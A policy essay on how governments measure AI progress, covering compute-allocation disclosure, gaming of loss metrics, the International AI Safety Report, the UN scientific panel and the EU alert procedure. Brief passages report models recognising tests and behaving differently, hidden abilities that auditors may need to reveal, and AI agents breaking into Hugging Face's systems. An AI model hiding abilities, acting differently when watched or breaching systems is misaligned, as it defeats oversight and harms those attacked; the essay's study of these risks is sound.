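An average hides less when it covers few companies. If a regulator publishes the average for two developers, each can work out the other's figure from its own. With three, each can work out the average of the other two. Publishing a broad range for each company, such as "AI writes 60–80% of code changes", would be safer but would hide changes within the range. A regulator could also collect exact figures and publish only the change since a base year, which would show an acceleration without revealing the figures themselves.

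Selective reporting needs a different remedy, a fixed list of indicators and dates, which makes a missing figure visible.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish every two weeks how they divided their computing power between serving customers, improving capabilities, other research and safeguards, and how much stood idle. In the paper's example, 64% goes to research on capabilities. Each report would include the method, an error estimate, the rates for converting different chips into one unit, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check each report.

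Companies could most easily evade this proposal by moving work to computers outside the company or by labelling capabilities research as something else. Much research improves both safety and capability, so a company could count more of it as safety research without lying. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but believe that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. They suggest that companies report the figures first within their SB 53 frameworks, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability for false statements.

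Companies can game loss too. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would satisfy any rule that sets a minimum loss. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, such as training on data that makes a model worse at predicting the test text. Kaplan adds that customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it look worse. By contrast, to make a combined capability score look worse, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results.

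Auditors would therefore need to read training code and data, and sometimes retrain a model to reveal abilities that its developer had hidden. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of their own staff. METR's experience suggests that the terms on redaction matter most. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. A law could go further and guarantee that a few agreed figures are published, such as the rate of progress compared with the year before, while the auditor and the regulator keep the evidence behind them confidential.

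## How expert judgement and indicators enter official assessments

Most ministers will see test results or a developer's loss curve, if at all, only in an *official assessment*, a report on the state of AI that experts write under a mandate from governments or an international body. Two such reports, the *International AI Safety Report* and the annual report of a new United Nations panel, are now meant to serve the whole world.

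An expert's view goes through several steps before it appears in an official assessment. Governments agree on a mandate, which sets the subjects, and experts are chosen to draft a text from published research. Outside reviewers comment on the draft, and governments may also comment or even approve the wording. The body then publishes the report and sets a date for the next. Any of these steps can affect an indicator. For example, the UN panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so its reports can't cover autonomous weapons. A writer short of space may also drop the caveat that made a figure accurate.

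### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of the science of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the work from the start. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field moves too fast for a yearly report, the team also released two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November 2025.

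More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to outside specialists, then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an advisory panel nominated by countries and international organisations. Governments could comment through their nominees but could not veto any of the text, because the writers had full discretion over the content. The chair is ultimately responsible for the report.

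The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. They can correct errors that outsiders would miss, but they have an interest in how the report describes their products. Publishing reviewers' comments with the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, would let readers judge how much the companies influenced the report.

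The 32 nominating countries and organisations include China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. American officials therefore have no nominee's work to defend when their government receives the report.

The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Unlike its predecessor, it leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, partly because the UN panel was going to cover broader concerns. Only one full edition covers those four subjects, so readers can't follow them from edition to edition.

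### What the 2026 edition says about measurement

Bengio and colleagues found no comprehensive, continuously updated account of what AI can do, and they call existing reviews, including their own, "static snapshots". Most developers don't track or disclose whether test questions appeared in their models' training data. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

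Two of the studies they cite show how far a single indicator can mislead. In one, experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks, so a survey of them would have wrongly indicated a speedup. In the other, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, so an average of the two scores would be inaccurate for both countries.

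The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but its chapter on AI in 2030 relies on a few series that a government could keep following:

- computing power for the largest training runs, which has grown about fivefold a year
- training efficiency, which has improved two- to sixfold a year
- the size of training datasets, which has grown 2.5-fold a year
- the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, which has doubled about every seven months.

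Investment and revenue also belong on the list because, according to the chapter, companies may cut spending on larger models if they don't recoup their investment.

The chapter's key points give 125-fold as the possible growth in computing power by 2030, but its main text gives about 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Fivefold growth a year gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five, so the two figures may have different starting dates. Even so, an official who read only the key points would expect training runs about 24 times smaller than an official who also read the main text.

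For this edition, the team also drew on new forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. In one pilot study, AI forecasting specialists gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would soon triple in speed, with two years bringing as much progress as the six years to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%, rising to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That ability would therefore be worth tracking as an early sign of faster progress.

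The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to acceleration. A government can test its plans against each of them, but they have no probabilities and almost any future would fit one of them, so the set can hardly turn out wrong. Numerical forecasts are more useful for learning because they can fail. The trend in the report, a doubling every seven months, would take the 80% time horizon from half an hour in late 2025 to 3.1 hours in mid-2027. METR measured a 3.1-hour horizon in May 2026, three months after the report came out and about a year earlier than the trend implied.

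### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Governments had argued for months over who would choose its members. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported during the negotiations that one draft proposed an independent appointment committee, but the next gave states a larger role. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal on the website of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, suggested a council of 40 states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts.

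Under the final rules, the Secretary-General runs an open call for nominations and the General Assembly appoints 40 experts to the UN's AI panel for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* warned that this limit could exclude leading researchers, and that powerful states could still quietly influence appointments.

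The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. American and Chinese institutions produced about 88% of the notable AI models of 2025, so the panel represents the world's governments much better than the places that build AI. But nationality is a poor guide to where members work. In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

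The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Governments heard a briefing twelve days before publication, according to the transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), but had no right to approve the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. Much of the outside scrutiny will therefore come after publication, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* gets it beforehand. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point.

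The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between annual reports. The first, on 21 September 2026, examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief's announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for a meeting of world leaders. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Publishing sooner is worth the reduced scrutiny, provided that the next annual report corrects any mistakes.

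According to the UN page for the *Preliminary Report*, the panel will publish another annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups. The Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the panel has to present its findings at every such meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel therefore can't easily postpone its report.

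The UN panel's assessment and the *International AI Safety Report* share people and evidence, so a conclusion that appears in both doesn't count as two independent confirmations. Bengio, who chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report for several of its main claims, and both assessments use METR's time horizons.

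### What happened to METR's doubling time

The summary of the UN report includes one of METR's best-known results, that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can accomplish has been doubling every four to seven months. It attributes the result to "one study". The table compares this with the version in the *International AI Safety Report* and with the summary line of a Reuters story published in The Express Tribune as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

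| Detail | Safety report, February 2026 | UN summary, July 2026 | News summary, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Seven months | Four to seven months | Four to seven months |
| What doubles | Length of task | Length of task | "Task complexity" |
| Comes from one study | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Covers only software tasks | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Success rate | 80% | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
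| Tasks are tidier than real work | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The UN panel kept two important caveats that the news summary left out. A reader of the summary could conclude that AI is improving this fast at every kind of task, including nursing and diplomacy. The change from "length" to "complexity" may have come from the UN report itself, where a caption describes METR's test as measuring task complexity.

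The range "four to seven months" mainly reflects a change of pace, which is what a government would most want to know, but it looks like a margin of error. A chart in the body of the report gives 6.6 months for the earlier part of the trend and 4.6 months since October 2024.

The missing success rate has little effect on the doubling time, but it matters a lot for the panel's next claim, that agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Suppose the best model in May 2026 could handle 16-hour tasks with 50% success and 3.1-hour tasks with 80% success. With a doubling time of 4.6 months, models would reach tasks that take a 40-hour working week in six months at 50% success, but in 17 months at 80%.

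The *International AI Safety Report* has a milder version of the same problem. Its chapters give the 80% success rate and warn that many workplaces would need a higher one, but its list of key developments says only that agents "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks. Few managers would call a one-in-five failure rate reliable. Both teams could avoid this problem by writing one sentence for each indicator that states the success rate and the kind of task, and using it unchanged in the summary, the chapters and the press release.

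The UN report gives even less detail about another indicator. It says AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code, but doesn't say which developers or whether they count lines or code changes.

### The EU panel's power to raise an alert

Under the EU's AI Act, expert judgement can start a legal procedure. The European Commission selects up to 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that advises its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. Article 90 allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

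An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing a board of member states, the Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself. It can also decide not to act. If the experts lack the information they need, they can ask the Commission to request it from the developer.

As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models fall below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The panel's alerts could address this weakness, because after an alert the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results and number of users. The experts would still need evidence that outsiders rarely have before a model is released. Each alert covers only one model, but the panel could create a regular series by publishing how many alerts it sends each year and which indicators prompted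 them.

### The climate panel's cycle and vocabulary

Governments have followed climate science since 1988 through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. According to Oweke, each assessment cycle takes six to seven years.

Such a long cycle would be far too slow for AI, because the technology could change almost beyond recognition between reports. But it leaves time for extensive review, and government approval makes it harder for ministers to dismiss a summary their own officials have accepted.

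The climate panel's vocabulary would be easier to copy. Since 2001 its authors have used words with fixed probabilities, so readers can compare their judgements from one report to the next:

| Report | Judgement that people caused most of the recent warming | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Likely | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Very likely | More than 90% |
| 2013 | Extremely likely | More than 95% |

By 2021 the authors stated human influence on warming as a fact. Even this series isn't perfectly consistent, because the 2001 and 2007 judgements were about greenhouse gases and the 2013 judgement was about human influence as a whole. Readers also tend to understand the words for likelihood as less extreme than the authors intend. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people interpreted these words more accurately when the numerical probabilities appeared next to them.

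The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. The same scale would suit AI well, since a panel could have high confidence that progress on software tasks has sped up but low confidence that the same is true of office work in general.

The AI assessments rarely make such distinctions. Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but they don't give a probability. They call it "plausible" that progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. If the next edition says "very likely", some readers will think the evidence has changed, even if the wording differs only because someone else wrote it.

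### Comparing one AI report with the next

Definitions can change between reports as well. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September, the UN panel found that the conditions for a loss of control had come together in a real system. Its brief used a broader definition, under which people need only be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people eventually stop could meet the UN definition but not the earlier one. The Hugging Face break-in was certainly new evidence, but the difference between the two findings may also reflect the change in definition.

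The term "systemic risk" has different meanings in science and law. In the *International AI Safety Report*, it means harm from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses, while in the AI Act it means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An official who applied the report's findings on systemic risk to the Act could regulate the wrong risks.

The UN panel calls AI "a moving target" because the term has referred to rule-based programs, machine learning, chatbots and now agents. A claim such as "AI risk has increased" may therefore describe a different technology each year, which is a fair objection to official assessments. Suspending assessments until the definitions settle would be worse, and assessors can make reports comparable without a permanent definition of AI. They could pick about 20 precise statements, repeat them word for word in every edition,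 and give each a new probability and confidence rating. When a definition has to change, they could apply the old and new versions to the same incident and publish both results.

Until then, numerical results with a named source are the safest to compare, but even they need checking. The *International AI Safety Report* quotes the forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the UN panel reports a score of 88% in 2026. But the first report describes the problems as "undergraduate-level" and the second as "Tiers 1–3", a set that extends to research mathematics. Readers have to look up both sets of problems to see how comparable the two figures are.

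### Legitimacy and credibility

Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, sees a conflict between political legitimacy and scientific credibility, both of which every such panel needs. An assessment gains political legitimacy when governments trust it because it responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs. To be scientifically credible, a panel must be free to publish what governments would prefer not to read. Too much government involvement damages the science, but reports can go unused if governments aren't involved enough.

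Oweke's main concern is that the UN panel has no settled rules. In the climate panel, a meeting of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and approve reports. Governments couldn't agree on these details for the AI panel and passed a vague resolution instead. The panel's chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules they will administer, with support from UN agencies that compete for mandates and money.

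Government demands could also pull the panel in different directions. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the EU emphasised scientific excellence and independence, China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue", and Iran spoke up for developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A report that tried to meet all these demands might have little room for measurement.

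The best reply is that the panel could not work if it needed government approval. If states had to agree on every line, it could hardly publish each year, and a country with large AI companies could delay any finding that hurt them. The preliminary report also suggests that broad membership can improve the evidence. It covers how poorly AI works in most of the world's 7,000 languages in much more depth than most assessments do, which matters to anyone in Kenya who wants to use a benchmark score from California.

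This reply makes a strong case about speed but doesn't answer Oweke's point about rules. The panel could address that point by publishing its procedures, each member's financial interests and the comments on its drafts, without giving states a veto. Oweke also thinks that the panel's freedom to choose its own methods is an advantage, and that no existing body could replace the panel if it fails.

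### Protecting a series from political pressure

Statistics offices have long dealt with governments that dislike their numbers. One defence is to publish a calendar of release dates well in advance, and another is to limit who sees the figures before release. The UK's Office for National Statistics ended routine early access for ministers in 2017.

Published methods help when these defences fail. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau had published weak job figures. The bureau's published methods could not prevent the dismissal, but they give outside economists a good chance of noticing if a successor changes the calculation.

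The AI assessments have only some of this protection. The UN panel has a date to work to, the May 2027 Dialogue, but the Safety Report has no comparable legal deadline and has so far appeared shortly before international summits. Neither has a public rule for choosing which indicators go into its summary. A government that wanted AI progress to look slower could therefore press for a different chart without changing any numbers. A fixed list of indicators, with an explanation for every addition or removal, would make this much harder.

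The UN panel's funding is another weak point. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions it says it could not have worked without. Any of the four could reduce its support after an unwelcome report. In September 2026, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). Such ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding, but they give a company or a government an easy reason to reject one. Several years of funding from the UN's regular budget would be safer, although that budget also depends on governments.

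### Resilience instead of prediction

Some researchers doubt that governments should rely so much on predicting AI risks. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, present a guide that three researchers developed with the support of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that also helps to run the *International AI Safety Report*. Traditional risk assessment multiplies two numbers:

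expected loss = probability × damage

For many AI risks, nobody knows the probability or the cost well. Suppose a cyberattack would cost a country €10 billion and its yearly probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost, is then between €10 million and €1 billion a year. That range is too wide for a minister to use in deciding whether to spend €100 million a year on prevention.

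The guide recommends making society more resilient by reducing its weak points, stopping harm from spreading and keeping the ability to adapt. A hospital that can work for a week without its computer network is safer from AI-assisted attacks, ordinary attacks, software faults and floods, and its staff can prepare without knowing which will come first. This is a convincing argument for measures that are cheap or useful against many dangers.

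This argument is weaker for expensive measures with a single purpose, because a government can't protect everything equally and has to decide where to start. Test results can help with that choice. If AI improves much faster at attacking networks than at helping with biology experiments, additional money should probably go to network security. Resilience can help a country restore a network after an attack, but it comes too late for some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic.

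Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé argue that uncertainty is no reason to postpone decisions. They don't reject evidence, and the ability to adapt "as knowledge evolves" depends on someone continuing to collect it. Bengio and colleagues include resilience among their ways of managing risk. In practice, the two groups disagree about how much a government should spend on forecasts compared with preparations.

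Governments also need indicators of how well prepared they are. Each year, a health ministry could run the same planned exercise, disconnecting a random sample of hospitals from their networks and recording how long each takes to resume urgent care. If the median fell from 12 hours to three, the ministry would know that its hospitals had become more resilient, whether or not that year's forecasts about AI were accurate.
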